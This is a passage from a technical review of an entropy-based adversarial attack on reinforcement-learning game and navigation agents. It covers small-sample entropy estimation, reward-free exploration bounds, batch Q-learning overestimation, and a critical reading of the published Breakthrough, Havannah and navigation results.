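where $m$ is the number of actions that the victim takes with non-zero probability. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, notes that for a fixed set of options both this bias and the variance of the estimate shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$. With twenty equally likely actions and 100 observations, the formula gives $19/200$, so the estimate is about 0.095 nats too low.

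The formula is only a first approximation and gets worse as data gets scarcer. Exact averages for a victim that chooses evenly among its moves are:

| Times the attacker has seen the state | Average estimate, two moves (true value 0.69) | Average estimate, twenty moves (true value 3.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 2.90 |

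The bias depends on how often the attacker has seen a state. This matters because the attacker needs to know which states have more entropy than others, and only a bias that was the same in every state would leave that ranking intact. In the table, a state seen fifty times with two equally likely actions gets a higher entropy estimate than a state seen twice with twenty equally likely actions. An attacker that relies on these estimates will favour states it has seen often over states where the victim's policy has more entropy.

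Board games make the imbalance severe, because every game passes through the opening while most late positions hardly ever recur. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded a million victim actions, which at 50 observations per state cover at most 20,000 states. If the attacker has twenty moves available each turn, its first four moves alone can follow 160,000 sequences, though some lead to the same position. The attacker does not need a good estimate for all of these positions, because it learns from 100,000 recorded transitions. If these all led to different states and the million observations were spread evenly among them, each state would get ten. In practice the opening positions would get far more and many others far fewer.

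### Correcting the estimate

The oldest remedy is the Miller-Madow correction, which adds the expected shortfall back:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{MM}} = \hat{H} + \frac{\hat{m}-1}{2N}$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the empirical Shannon entropy and $\hat{m}$ is usually the number of different actions seen so far. For a state seen once, $\hat{m}$ is 1 and the correction is zero. For the fair two-way choice seen twice, the corrected estimate is 0 if the moves match and 0.94 if they differ. The correction raises the average estimate from 0.35 to 0.47, which is still too low, even though 0.94 is above the maximum entropy of a two-way choice.

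*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) explains that the correction can use the number of available options instead, when that number is known. A board-game attacker can use this version because it knows how many legal moves the victim has, but the correction can be too large if the victim never makes most of those moves. For example, if a victim with twenty legal moves makes the same one all fifty times, the correction adds $19/100$, or 0.19 nats, to an entropy that may well be zero. It adds more in states with more legal moves.

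The jackknife, another standard method, recomputes the estimate with each observation left out in turn and uses the differences to project what the estimate would be with unlimited data. For a fair two-way choice observed twice, it gives either 0 or 1.39. These average to the true entropy of 0.69, but each individual estimate is off by about 0.69. An attacker seeking the highest score would therefore favour states whose entropy happened to be overestimated.

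Statisticians still work on this problem because small samples also arise elsewhere, such as in counting species or checking whether a language model gives consistent answers. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes an estimator for samples of around ten. It is based on the "missing mass", the total probability of everything not yet seen. Given a guess at the missing mass, the method scales down the observed frequencies to make room for it, then calculates how much probability a new sample of the same size would miss on average. It searches for a guess that matches this calculated average, and computes the entropy from the corresponding adjusted frequencies.

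McCabe and Huang tested the estimator with ten samples on 72 distributions with between 2 and 50 categories. It had the lowest average error for every type of distribution when the categories outnumbered the samples, and the lowest or second-lowest in all but one case when they did not. An attacker with about ten observations per state could use it instead of the plain count. But if all ten observations are the same action, it gives a missing mass of zero and an entropy of zero, as counting does. McCabe and Huang also point out that no estimator is unbiased in general, and that those with little bias may vary a lot from sample to sample.

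Corrections can also hide a shortage of data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several of them on estimates of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and cannot be negative. The Miller-Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits with enough data, but with sparse data it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates below −3. The other corrections also failed, but their results still looked plausible. Paninski warns that estimates can remain biased after correction and that standard confidence intervals greatly understate the error. Developers who test an agent this way should report how many observations they had for each state, since the estimates alone may not show that they are unreliable.

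### The cost of using Rényi entropy

Algorithm 1 computes Shannon entropy, but the experiments that count actions use Rényi entropy of order 0.5, to which the Miller-Madow formula does not apply. Rényi entropy of this order takes the square root of each probability, which inflates small probabilities, so rare actions affect it much more than they affect Shannon entropy. Those are the actions a small sample misses.

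Suppose that in some state a victim has one favourite move and plays each of nineteen others with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Those nineteen moves raise the Rényi entropy from zero to 0.12 nats, but the Shannon entropy to only 0.002 nats. The attacker would have to watch more than 5,000 moves in that state, on average, to see even one of the nineteen.

Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how the need for data grows with the number of options, $k$. For orders below 1, counting requires a number of observations that grows as $k^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the order. At order 0.5 that is $k^2$. Wang (2026), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation*, has since found how the requirement grows for the best possible estimator at every non-integer order. To get within $\delta$ of the true value at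 order 0.5, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\delta^2 \log k}$$

observations. The known result for Shannon entropy is $k/(\delta \log k) + (\log k)^2/\delta^2$. These are growth rates for the hardest possible distribution and leave out constant factors, so they do not give the number of games an attacker must play. They do show that doubling the number of legal moves can roughly quadruple the data needed at order 0.5, while for Shannon entropy it can roughly double it.

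An attacker with little data could instead use the entropy of order 2, $-\log \sum_i \pi_i^2$, for which Acharya and colleagues found that a number of observations proportional to $\sqrt{k}/\delta^2$ is enough. The sum is the probability that two independent choices match, and the share of matching pairs among the recorded actions is an unbiased estimate of it. However, order 2 gives little weight to rare actions, so an attacker using it would overlook a victim that makes an occasional mistake.

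### How the victim picks its actions

Even a perfect estimate describes only the actions the victim takes, and the same trained network can act in different ways. SLM Lab, a reinforcement-learning framework, offers two rules for turning action values into actions. One samples from a softmax of the values. The other, called $\varepsilon$-greedy, picks the highest-valued action except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, when it picks at random. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the threshold in Theorem 2.)

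Ignoring ties, a greedy victim ($\varepsilon = 0$) has zero entropy in every state, like the victim in Theorem 1, so an attacker that counts actions learns nothing however many games it watches. The victim's network may rate two moves as almost equal, but the victim's actions do not reveal this.

An $\varepsilon$-greedy victim produces a signal, but not a useful one, because its policy entropy depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the number of legal moves, $n$. If the random choice can land on any legal move, the greedy move has probability $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/n$ and every other move has $\varepsilon/n$. The action values determine which move is greedy but don't change these probabilities. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Rényi entropy of order 0.5 is 1.66 nats with twenty legal moves and 1.23 with ten. An attacker maximising it would therefore seek positions where the victim has many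 legal moves, regardless of whether the victim is about to win or lose.

Even that signal is weaker in small samples. After 50 observations, the average estimate is about 0.89 nats with twenty moves and 0.80 with ten, because most of the random moves have not yet appeared. The gap between the two is therefore about 0.09 nats instead of 0.43.

The argument for the attack relies on how close the victim's action values are, and the victim's actions reveal this only if it samples them from its softmax. Fujimoto and colleagues describe their board-game agents as $\varepsilon$-greedy but do not say whether the victim was playing greedily, $\varepsilon$-greedily or by sampling from a softmax when they recorded its million actions.

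The omission affects how the results can be interpreted. If the recorded victim was greedy, every state in the table scored zero, and because states outside the table scored −1, the attacker could learn only to stay in recorded states. If the victim was $\varepsilon$-greedy, the attacker learned to give it more legal moves. Either way, a successful attack would not be evidence that the victim's uncertainty made it vulnerable. Anyone repeating the experiment could test these explanations by training a second attacker on the number of legal moves alone, and a third on a reward of zero for every recorded state.

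Deployed agents are often greedy. By default, Ray, a machine-learning library, lowers a deep Q-network's share of random moves from 100% to 5% during training and turns exploration off for evaluation. If a developer deploys the agent as it was evaluated, the agent takes the same action every time it reaches a given state, so an attacker that estimates entropy by counting actions will find none. The agent may still do badly in some states, and attackers that use other methods may find them.

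### When states rarely repeat

Counting fails when the attacker rarely sees the same state twice, as in driving. The attacker can group similar states and count actions within each group, but this can overestimate the victim's entropy. If a greedy victim goes left in half the states of a group and right in the other half, the estimate for that group is 0.69 nats, although the true entropy in each state is zero. The same error occurs if the victim's actions depend on earlier events that the attacker's state description leaves out.

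The alternative is to fit a model, such as a neural network, that takes a state and predicts the probability of each action. Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, imitate a victim in order to attack it, but here the attacker only needs the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Training adjusts the model, $q$, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means lowering the average of $-\log q(a \mid s)$. On fresh data from the same victim, this average loss has an expected value of

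$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(a \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[H_{\text{vic}}(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D(s)\right]$$

where $H_{\text{vic}}$ is the victim's Shannon entropy and $D$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Since $D$ is never negative, the loss on fresh data puts a ceiling on the victim's average entropy, apart from sampling error. If the loss is 0.2 nats, the victim cannot be very uncertain on average, though it may be in a few states.

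The same loss helps to detect a model that has memorised its data. Such a model predicts the recorded actions with too much confidence, so its own average entropy is well below its loss on fresh data. In *Estimation Bias in Maximum Entropy Models*, Macke, Murray and Latham studied much smaller models, which describe the activity of groups of neurons through pairwise interactions. They found that when such a model fits the data well, it underestimates entropy by the number of parameters divided by twice the number of observations. The counting formula has the same form, because a list of $m$ probabilities that must add up to 1 has $m - 1$ free parameters. The rule does not apply directly to a large neural network, which may have more parameters than observations.

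A model that is too simple overestimates the entropy instead. Like grouping states, it averages over situations in which the victim behaves differently, so the estimate includes those differences as well as the victim's actual randomness. A fitted model also produces estimates for states unlike any in its data. An attacker trained to seek high entropy may head for states where the model overestimates it.

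### Continuous actions

Dividing continuous actions such as steering angles into ranges lets the attacker count them, but halving the width of narrow ranges adds about 0.69 nats to the entropy and doubles the number of options to count. A common alternative is to fit a Gaussian (bell curve) to the victim's actions in each state. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, its entropy is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2} \log (2\pi e \sigma^2)$$

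The entropy is 1.42 nats when $\sigma = 1$ and −0.88 nats when $\sigma = 0.1$. A perfectly consistent victim has $\sigma = 0$ and an entropy of minus infinity, so the attacker has to set a minimum for $\sigma$.

The entropy estimate also depends on the units. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians adds 4.05 nats in every state. This does not change the ranking of states, but the attacker maximises a total over time, and episodes may vary in length. Longer episodes earn more if most scores are positive, and shorter ones if most are negative, so the choice of units could determine whether the attacker prolongs the encounter or ends it.

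Small samples bias this estimate downwards too. If the actions really are Gaussian and the attacker uses the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the entropy estimate is too low by an average of 0.25 nats with five observations of a state, and 0.02 nats with fifty. On a road, the attacker can rarely observe each state even five times, so it would normally train a network to predict the mean and standard deviation from the state. Like any fitted model, the network would make errors.

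Assuming a Gaussian can cause a larger error than having too few samples. If a victim avoids an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each, its true entropy is −0.19 nats. A single Gaussian fitted to these actions also covers the gap between the two routes, so its entropy is 1.42 nats. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so with enough data, fitting one to non-Gaussian actions always overestimates the victim's entropy. A mixture of several Gaussians can represent the two routes separately, but it has more parameters and needs more observations.

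## Exploring the game and training the attacker without a reward

To steer the victim into states where it is uncertain, the attacker has to learn how its own moves and the victim's replies change the state, as well as where those uncertain states are. Fujimoto and colleagues take their method from research on reward-free exploration, which means collecting data about an environment so that an agent can later compute a good policy for any reward function. Researchers in this area mostly want to reduce the data needed when a designer expects to try many reward functions, and their work is not about attacks.

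### One record for every reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues split reinforcement learning into two phases in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the exploration phase, an agent plays fixed-length games without a reward and records the states and actions. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must find a near-optimal policy from the record, without playing again.

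The agent first estimates the transition probabilities by counting:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ was taken in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of times state $s'$ followed. Given a reward function, a standard planning method can then work backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. If the reward function changes, this calculation must be repeated, but no more games need to be played.

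Jin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimated value of every policy under every reward function is within $\epsilon$ of its true value. The value of the policy the agent picks is then within $3\epsilon$ of the best. The agent can lose $\epsilon$ by underrating the best policy, $\epsilon$ by overrating the one it picks, and $\epsilon$ because the planning method is approximate.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can never collect enough data on them. Jin and colleagues ignore any state that no policy can reach with more than a small probability, because such a state adds almost nothing to the value of any policy. For a game with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and an allowed error of $\epsilon = 1$, the cut-off probability is 1 in 20,000.

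To reach the other states, their algorithm goes through every combination of state and step. For each one, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and trains on that reward with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. It then records data by playing each game with one of the resulting policies, picked at random. Playing random moves would not work in general, because a random walk can take exponentially long to reach distant states.

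### How many games exploration takes

The number of games needed depends on the number of states, $S$, actions, $A$, and steps in a game, $L$ (which researchers usually write as $H$, also the symbol for entropy), and on the allowed error, $\epsilon$. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Its last column uses the example above and gives the second player, if there is one, 4 actions.

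| What the data must support | Number of games | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward, with the 2020 algorithm by Jin and colleagues | $L^5S^2A/\epsilon^2 + L^7S^4A/\epsilon$ | $4 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Any reward, with the best algorithm known now | $L^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^7$ |
| Any reward, if transition probabilities are the same at every step | $L^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^6$ |
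| A limited set of rewards chosen in advance | $L^3SA/\epsilon^2 + L^4S^2A/\epsilon$ | $4 \times 10^8$ |
| Any reward, with two players who are both learning | $L^3S^2AB/\epsilon^2$ | $1.6 \times 10^8$ |

The 2020 algorithm needs many samples here because of its sample bound's second term, which matters less as the allowed error shrinks. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes part of this sample requirement to learning about one state at a time. Later algorithms explore the whole environment together and give the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

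*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that every algorithm needs at least $L^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ games, up to constant and logarithmic factors, when the transition probabilities may change from step to step. For a ten-step game, the proof covers errors up to 0.2, and at 0.2 the formula gives $10^9$ games. A board game against a fixed victim is easier because neither the rules nor the victim's policy changes during play.

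Supporting any reward takes about $S$ times as many games as supporting one, as both Jin and colleagues and *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found. In reward-agnostic exploration, a limited set of rewards is chosen in advance. This takes fewer games than supporting any reward only when the allowed error is small. The number of games the 2023 algorithm needs includes a second term, which comes to $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ in the example. Ridel and Cohen reduced this term to $4 \times 10^8$, which is still more games than the best algorithm that supports any reward needs at this error.

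The attacker might be able to use these methods, which need less data, because it has only one reward to maximise. The victim's policy is fixed, so its true entropy in each state is set before exploration begins, although the attacker does not yet know it. The empirical entropy depends on the data, however, so an attacker that wants these methods' guarantee should count the victim's actions in one set of games and record transitions in another.

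With several players, researchers usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. The two-player figure in the table comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (Qiao and Wang, 2024). For more players, *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound that grows with the product of all the players' action counts, which is 256 for four players with 4 actions each. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm whose bound grows only with the sum, which would be 16, but it learns with the reward available.

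If the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker needs only a best response to that policy, not an equilibrium. The victim is then part of the attacker's environment, so the single-agent figures apply until the victim starts learning again.

### The bound that the attack paper borrows

Fujimoto and colleagues base their guarantee on *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020). Zhang and colleagues look for a policy that visits all state-action pairs as evenly as possible, rather than aiming at each state separately. They measure evenness by the Rényi entropy of the visits, which covers both where the agent goes and what it does there.

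A chain of five states illustrates why exploration has to cover actions as well as states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A policy that spreads its visits evenly over the states alone always takes the same action in a given state, so it never tries half of the transitions. A policy that maximises Rényi entropy of order 0.5 over states and actions covers all ten transitions after 43 samples on average.

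Rényi entropy of low order suits exploration because it drops sharply when any state-action pair becomes very rare. In a two-state example with one hard-to-reach state, the policy that maximised Shannon entropy needed 88 samples on average to see every pair. Maximising Rényi entropy instead reduced this to 47 samples at order 0.5 and 39 at order 0.1, while the best possible policy needed 32.

Theorem 3 in the attack paper restates the main theorem from Zhang and colleagues. For each of the $L$ steps, take a policy that maximises the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ over states and actions at that step. Then record $M$ games, choosing one of these policies at random for each. The theorem requires

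$$M \geq c \left(\frac{L^2SA}{\epsilon}\right)^{2(\beta+1)} \frac{L}{A} \log\left(\frac{SAL}{p\,\epsilon}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where $c$ is a constant that neither paper specifies. With probability at least $1-p$, a planning algorithm can then find a policy within $3\epsilon$ of the best for any reward function. The formula matches the original, and the steps of the original proof do lead to it.

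At order 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the exponent is 3. In the example, $L^2SA/\epsilon$ is 40,000, and its cube is $6.4 \times 10^{13}$. Multiplying by $L/A = 2.5$ gives $1.6 \times 10^{14}$. With a failure probability of 0.1, the logarithm is 10.6, so the theorem requires about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ games, times $c$. It then guarantees a policy that loses at most 3 out of a possible total reward of 10.

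The exponent is 3 because of the choice of order. As the order approaches zero, the exponent falls to 2 and the number of games required drops by a factor of 40,000, to about $4.2 \times 10^{10}$. But Zhang and colleagues found that order 0 was less stable in practice and did slightly worse.

Fujimoto and colleagues recorded $10^5$ transitions, which would be 10,000 ten-step games. If $c$ is 1, the theorem requires 170 billion times as many for a game with only 100 states. Ten times as many states would raise the requirement more than a thousandfold. The theorem also assumes that the attacker already has the exact entropy-maximising policies, and does not count the work of finding them. Its requirement is enough data for the worst case, so an attack can succeed with much less, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that the published attack would.

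### What Corollary 1 proves

Corollary 1 is Theorem 3 with the victim's empirical entropy as the reward function, so the planned policy collects nearly as much empirical entropy as any policy could. The theorem applies to this reward even though the attacker computes it from its own data, because the guarantee covers all reward functions at once.

Zhang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but the attack's rewards span a range of about 4. A victim with twenty legal moves can have an entropy of 3.0 nats, and the attack gives some states a reward of −1. The rewards can be rescaled to fit, but keeping the same error in nats then requires dividing $\epsilon$ by 4. At order 0.5, this multiplies the required number of games by about 64.

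The corollary does not show that the attacker comes close to maximising the victim's true entropy. If the estimate is off by at most $\eta$ in every state, the policy could fall short of the true maximum by

$$3\epsilon + 2L\eta$$

The second part arises because the attacker may overrate its own policy by $\eta$ at each step and underrate a better one by the same amount. With ten steps and $\eta = 0.1$ nats, this adds 2 nats. Errors of this size are common with small samples, and Corollary 1 sets no minimum number of victim actions that the attacker must count.

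Nor does the corollary mention the victim's return, so it guarantees no harm to the victim, however much data the attacker collects.

### Exploration that rewards a different kind of variety

The theorem requires exploration that spreads visits over states and actions. The attack's Algorithm 2 instead rewards the attacker for the Rényi entropy of its own action probabilities in its current state. These probabilities are a softmax of the action values that the attacker learns by deep Q-learning. The reward is therefore higher when the probabilities are more even, regardless of how often the attacker has visited that state.

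If every state offers the same number of moves and every game has the same length, the attacker can earn the maximum at every step by choosing moves uniformly at random. This random walk can explore badly. In the five-state chain, it needs about 69 samples on average to cover all ten transitions, compared with 43 for the policy that Zhang and colleagues recommend. In a chain of twenty states, it spends only about one step in 500,000 in the last state.

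Zhang and colleagues also tried planning from data that a random policy had collected. This approach failed in a maze of connected rooms. With a simulated hopping robot, the resulting policy scored 78, compared with 973 from their own exploration method.

In real board games the number of legal moves varies and games end at different times, so the attack's exploration reward does more than produce random play. It also favours positions where the attacker has many moves, and long games, because each extra move earns more entropy while a finished game has none. Fujimoto and colleagues took the longer games they saw during exploration as evidence that the attacker was exploring adequately, but the reward would lengthen games anyway.

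A tester can measure coverage by counting how many different state-action pairs the explorer visits in a fixed number of games and comparing this with the count for a random player. If the two counts are similar, the exploration stage has added little. Coverage may also be too low if the trained attacker keeps reaching states missing from the recorded data. A tester can also check how often the attacker won the recorded games. In the published experiments, it won less than 1% of them, so the data contained very few examples of how to beat the victim.

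### From recorded games to an attack policy

After exploring, the attacker records games against the victim with its softmax policy, then plans with a batch version of deep Q-learning. A neural network with seven hidden layers of 256 units learns to predict the total future entropy that each of the attacker's moves will bring. For a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, the network's target is

$$y = r(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

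where $r(s)$ is the empirical entropy of the victim's policy in $s$. The network makes 10,000 updates, each on 256 transitions drawn from the record, so it uses each transition about 26 times on average.

The attack uses Rényi entropy of order 0.5 for both exploration and planning. Zhang and colleagues argue for a low order because of how it covers rare states and actions, which does not support using the same order to score the victim's uncertainty. The order used for that score can change which states the attacker seeks. Suppose that in one state the victim plays each of two equally good moves half the time. In another it has twenty legal moves and plays its favourite, except for one time in ten, when it picks any legal move at random. Shannon entropy is 0.69 nats in the first state and 0.59 in the second, so an attacker maximising it prefers the first. Rényi entropy is 0.69 in the first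 and 1.66 in the second, so an attacker maximising it strongly prefers the second. If a test attacker mainly seeks positions where the victim has many legal moves, retraining it with Shannon entropy will help show whether the order is responsible.

#### The reward for unseen states

Fujimoto and colleagues give a reward of −1 to every state that did not come up during the recording stage, so that the attacker learns to avoid them. Entropy is never negative, so an unseen state always gets a lower reward than a recorded one.

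However, batch learning uses only the rewards on recorded transitions. If the attacker never tried a move that leads somewhere unexplored, no transition records the −1 for that move. The penalty can apply only to states that appear among the transitions but not in the tally of victim actions, and if both records come from the same games, there will be few such states. A tester should count the transitions that carry the penalty. If there are almost none, making the penalty larger will have little effect, and the attacker has little protection against straying from its data.

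The penalty also vanishes after a single observation, when the attacker still has almost no data about the state. Ridel and Cohen's planning method reduces its penalty more gradually. For each state and action, it subtracts an amount from the reward that depends on how uncertain the estimated transitions are, so a move the attacker had tried only once would still be penalised.

#### The discount factor

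The attacker that learns from entropy uses a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward ten moves away counts for $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth of an immediate one. The present move carries half of the total weight, and the next three carry most of the rest. This attacker will rarely accept a loss now for a gain later. A move that gives up 1 nat of entropy immediately would have to add 1 nat at every later step to make up for it, compared with 0.11 nats per step under a discount factor of 0.9.

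The attackers trained on game results or random rewards for comparison use a discount factor of 0.9, and Fujimoto and colleagues do not explain the difference. An attacker learning from results needs to look further ahead, because a win or loss comes only at the end of the game. But the comparison then changes both the reward and the discount factor. Training an entropy attacker at 0.9 would help to separate their effects. If it performs much worse, the short horizon was part of the reason for the original entropy attacker's success.

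### Why batch learning overrates moves it has never seen

The shorter horizon could help because batch learners tend to overrate actions that are missing from their data. The target formula takes the maximum value over all moves available in the next state, including moves the attacker never tried there. The network still estimates a value for each of these, but no recorded result corrects it. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the maximum tends to select one that is too high.

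Suppose four moves are all worth 1. The data cover one of them, and the network estimates its value correctly. For each of the other three, the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, independently of the others. These estimates are right on average, but seven times out of eight at least one of them is too high, so the highest of the four estimates averages 1.44 instead of 1.

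The network then uses this inflated figure as a target for earlier moves, so the error builds up. If taking the maximum adds an error of $e$ in every state, the total error in the value, $b$, satisfies $b = \gamma(b + e)$, which gives

$$b = \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $e = 0.44$, the total is 0.44 at a discount factor of 0.5 and about 3.9 at 0.9. The entropy attacker may therefore have learned more reliably from the same data than the attacker trained on game results, for reasons unrelated to entropy.

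An attacker that learns while playing corrects many of these errors. It tries the overrated move, gets a worse result than it estimated and lowers its estimate. A batch learner cannot do this, and in a board game most moves are missing from its data. If each position has twenty legal moves and the 100,000 recorded transitions all start from different positions, the data include only 5% of the moves in each.

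One remedy is to restrict the learner to actions similar to the recorded ones, as batch-constrained Q-learning does. Zhang and colleagues used this method to plan in their experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues mention it as an option, but for their experiments they describe ordinary deep Q-learning on a fixed data set, without this restriction.

Other methods make the learner pessimistic about states and actions that the data cover poorly. Ridel and Cohen's penalty does this in games small enough to count every state. Conservative Q-learning applies a similar idea to neural networks by adding a training term that lowers the values of actions outside the data. Qiao and Wang, who study exploration in two-player games, replace poorly covered states in the estimated game with a single state that play can never leave. All of these methods reduce the damage from poor exploration, but they can still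 make an attacker overlook a strong move that is absent from the data.

A tester can easily detect overrating in a test run by comparing the total entropy the attacker predicts with the total it collects, using the same discount factor and entropy table. If the prediction is much higher, the attacker is probably relying on moves it has overrated. With at most twenty legal moves for the victim and a discount factor of 0.5, the total cannot exceed $2 \log 20$, or 6.0 nats, so any higher prediction must be wrong. Predicted values that keep rising while the attack gets weaker are another sign of overrating.

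An attacker that still has access to the victim can also play more games with its new policy, add them to the record and train again. This would give it data on the moves it had overrated and improve the entropy estimates in the states it now visits most, but it would require more encounters with the victim. Fujimoto and colleagues expect that there are more efficient ways to learn from a victim's entropy.

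## What the attack did in the published experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tried the attack on two board games and a navigation task. In the board games, they tested both attackers that could read the victim's policy and attackers that saw only its actions. In Breakthrough, the entropy attacker that saw only actions won nearly every game, while the one that could read the policy won almost none. They have no clear explanation for this difference, and several causes unrelated to the victim's uncertainty could have produced it.

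### The victims and the test games

The board-game victims were deep Q-networks, each trained for 500,000 games of Breakthrough, Havannah or Connect-4 against an opponent that moved at random. (In Havannah, players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board and try to complete a ring or link certain corners or sides.) The victims won 95% to 99% of their games against random players. Self-play, in which an agent practises against itself, produced no agents that won consistently. The paper reports attacks on the Breakthrough and Havannah victims only.

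The researchers trained ten attackers of each type, all against the same victim. The spread among the ten shows how much the results depend on luck in the attacker's training, but not whether a second Breakthrough victim would have had the same weaknesses.

The experiments compared the entropy attacker with three others. The first learned from game results. The second's reward was the negative of the victim's value, an idea from the group's AAAI-21 paper. The third's reward was the number of moves it had made so far.

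In test games both sides always played the move they valued most, so from the usual starting position they would have played the same game every time. To vary the games, the researchers had a random player take the attacker's side for the opening, which typically lasted 5 to 10 moves per player. The attacker then finished the game. The researchers ran this test every 500 training games, typically with 100 test games each time.

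This method handicaps the attacker, because the victim plays properly during the opening while the other side moves at random. Breakthrough games against the attacker that learned from results lasted about 21 moves. If that figure counts both players' moves and includes the opening, an opening of five moves each takes up nearly half the game, and one of ten moves each takes up nearly all of it. Some attackers with win rates near zero may have taken over positions that were already lost. A tester could check this by letting a strong search program take over from the same positions.

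Win rates measured over 100 games also have sampling error. A measured rate of 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, and an attacker that wins none of 100 games could still have a true win rate of 3%.

### Attackers that could read the victim's policy

These attackers learned while playing, over as many as 100,000 games. The table gives their results at the end of training.

| What the attacker's reward was | Breakthrough wins | Breakthrough moves per game | Havannah wins | Havannah moves per game |
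|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game result | near 0% | 21 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Negative of the victim's value | 40 ± 15% | 90 ± 5 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Number of moves made | just under 20 ± 10% | slightly over 90 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Victim's entropy | near 0% | rose during training | 50 ± 10% | 64 ± 2 |

In Breakthrough, all ten entropy attackers made games longer, and none learned to win. Fujimoto and colleagues count longer games as a successful attack because game length is their measure of side effects. But extra moves add to an entropy attacker's total reward, so it gains by prolonging the game even if the victim's uncertainty does no harm. The attacker rewarded for the number of moves also lengthened games, and it won nearly a fifth of them with no information about the victim's policy.

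The value-minimising attacker has a similar incentive once the victim's value estimate is negative. If that estimate is −0.5, the attacker's reward is 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in such positions indefinitely is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$, while winning at once is worth about 1. This could be why its games ran to 90 moves even though it was able to win many of them. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar reward, but shifts it so that it can never be positive, to stop an agent from collecting reward by cycling through the same states.

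The attacker that learned from game results is a poor benchmark in Breakthrough, so matching its win rate is no achievement. It lost almost every game, but because discounting shrinks the penalty for a later loss, it still had an incentive to prolong games. The other three types of attacker played longer games, but its games stayed at about 21 moves in all ten runs, which suggests that it hardly learned anything. Fujimoto and colleagues call the Breakthrough victim the stronger of the two because this attacker almost never beat it, so their judgement also depends on a weak opponent.

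In Havannah, the entropy attacker won about half its games, compared with about 40% for the others. The paper does not define its ± figures. If ±10 is the standard deviation across ten attackers, and the other groups varied as much, the gap is a little over two standard errors. If ±10 is a standard error, the gap could easily be due to chance. The paper's discussion calls the entropy attacker's win rate "similar" to that of the attacker trained on results.

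The Havannah games also got shorter, by about six moves, and they did so with all ten entropy attackers. By the paper's measure of side effects, the attack improved the victim's situation. The entropy attacker looks successful only by game length in Breakthrough and only by win rate in Havannah. Anyone repeating the test should choose one measure of harm beforehand, most obviously the victim's average return.

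### Cooperative navigation

In the navigation task, three agents move around a flat area and try to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Fujimoto and colleagues trained them with MADDPG, a method in which each agent acts on its own observations but learns from every agent's observations and actions. They trained a normal group, a group with an entropy attacker and a group with a value-minimising attacker for two million time steps.

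Three normal agents interacted for 500 steps. An attacker then replaced one of them, and the test continued to step 1,000. A control group kept all three normal agents. The researchers ran each version ten times.

With the value-minimising attacker, the group's reward fell and then levelled off at about −14.0 ± 5.0. With the entropy attacker, it kept falling and the runs spread further apart. The published plot's axis extends to −1,000. This is the paper's clearest case of an entropy attacker reducing the reward its victims trained for.

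#### Losing a teammate

Some of the loss must come from the group having one fewer member covering landmarks. The code for OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*, which the experiment used, allows a rough calculation of how much. At each step the code finds the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent. Each agent's reward is the negative of the sum of these three distances, minus 1 for every agent it touches. The code counts an agent as touching itself, so each one always loses at least 1. Finally, it adds up the three agents' rewards:

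$$R = -3\sum_{\text{landmarks}} d_{\text{nearest}} - 3 - 2c$$

where $c$ is the number of pairs of agents in contact.

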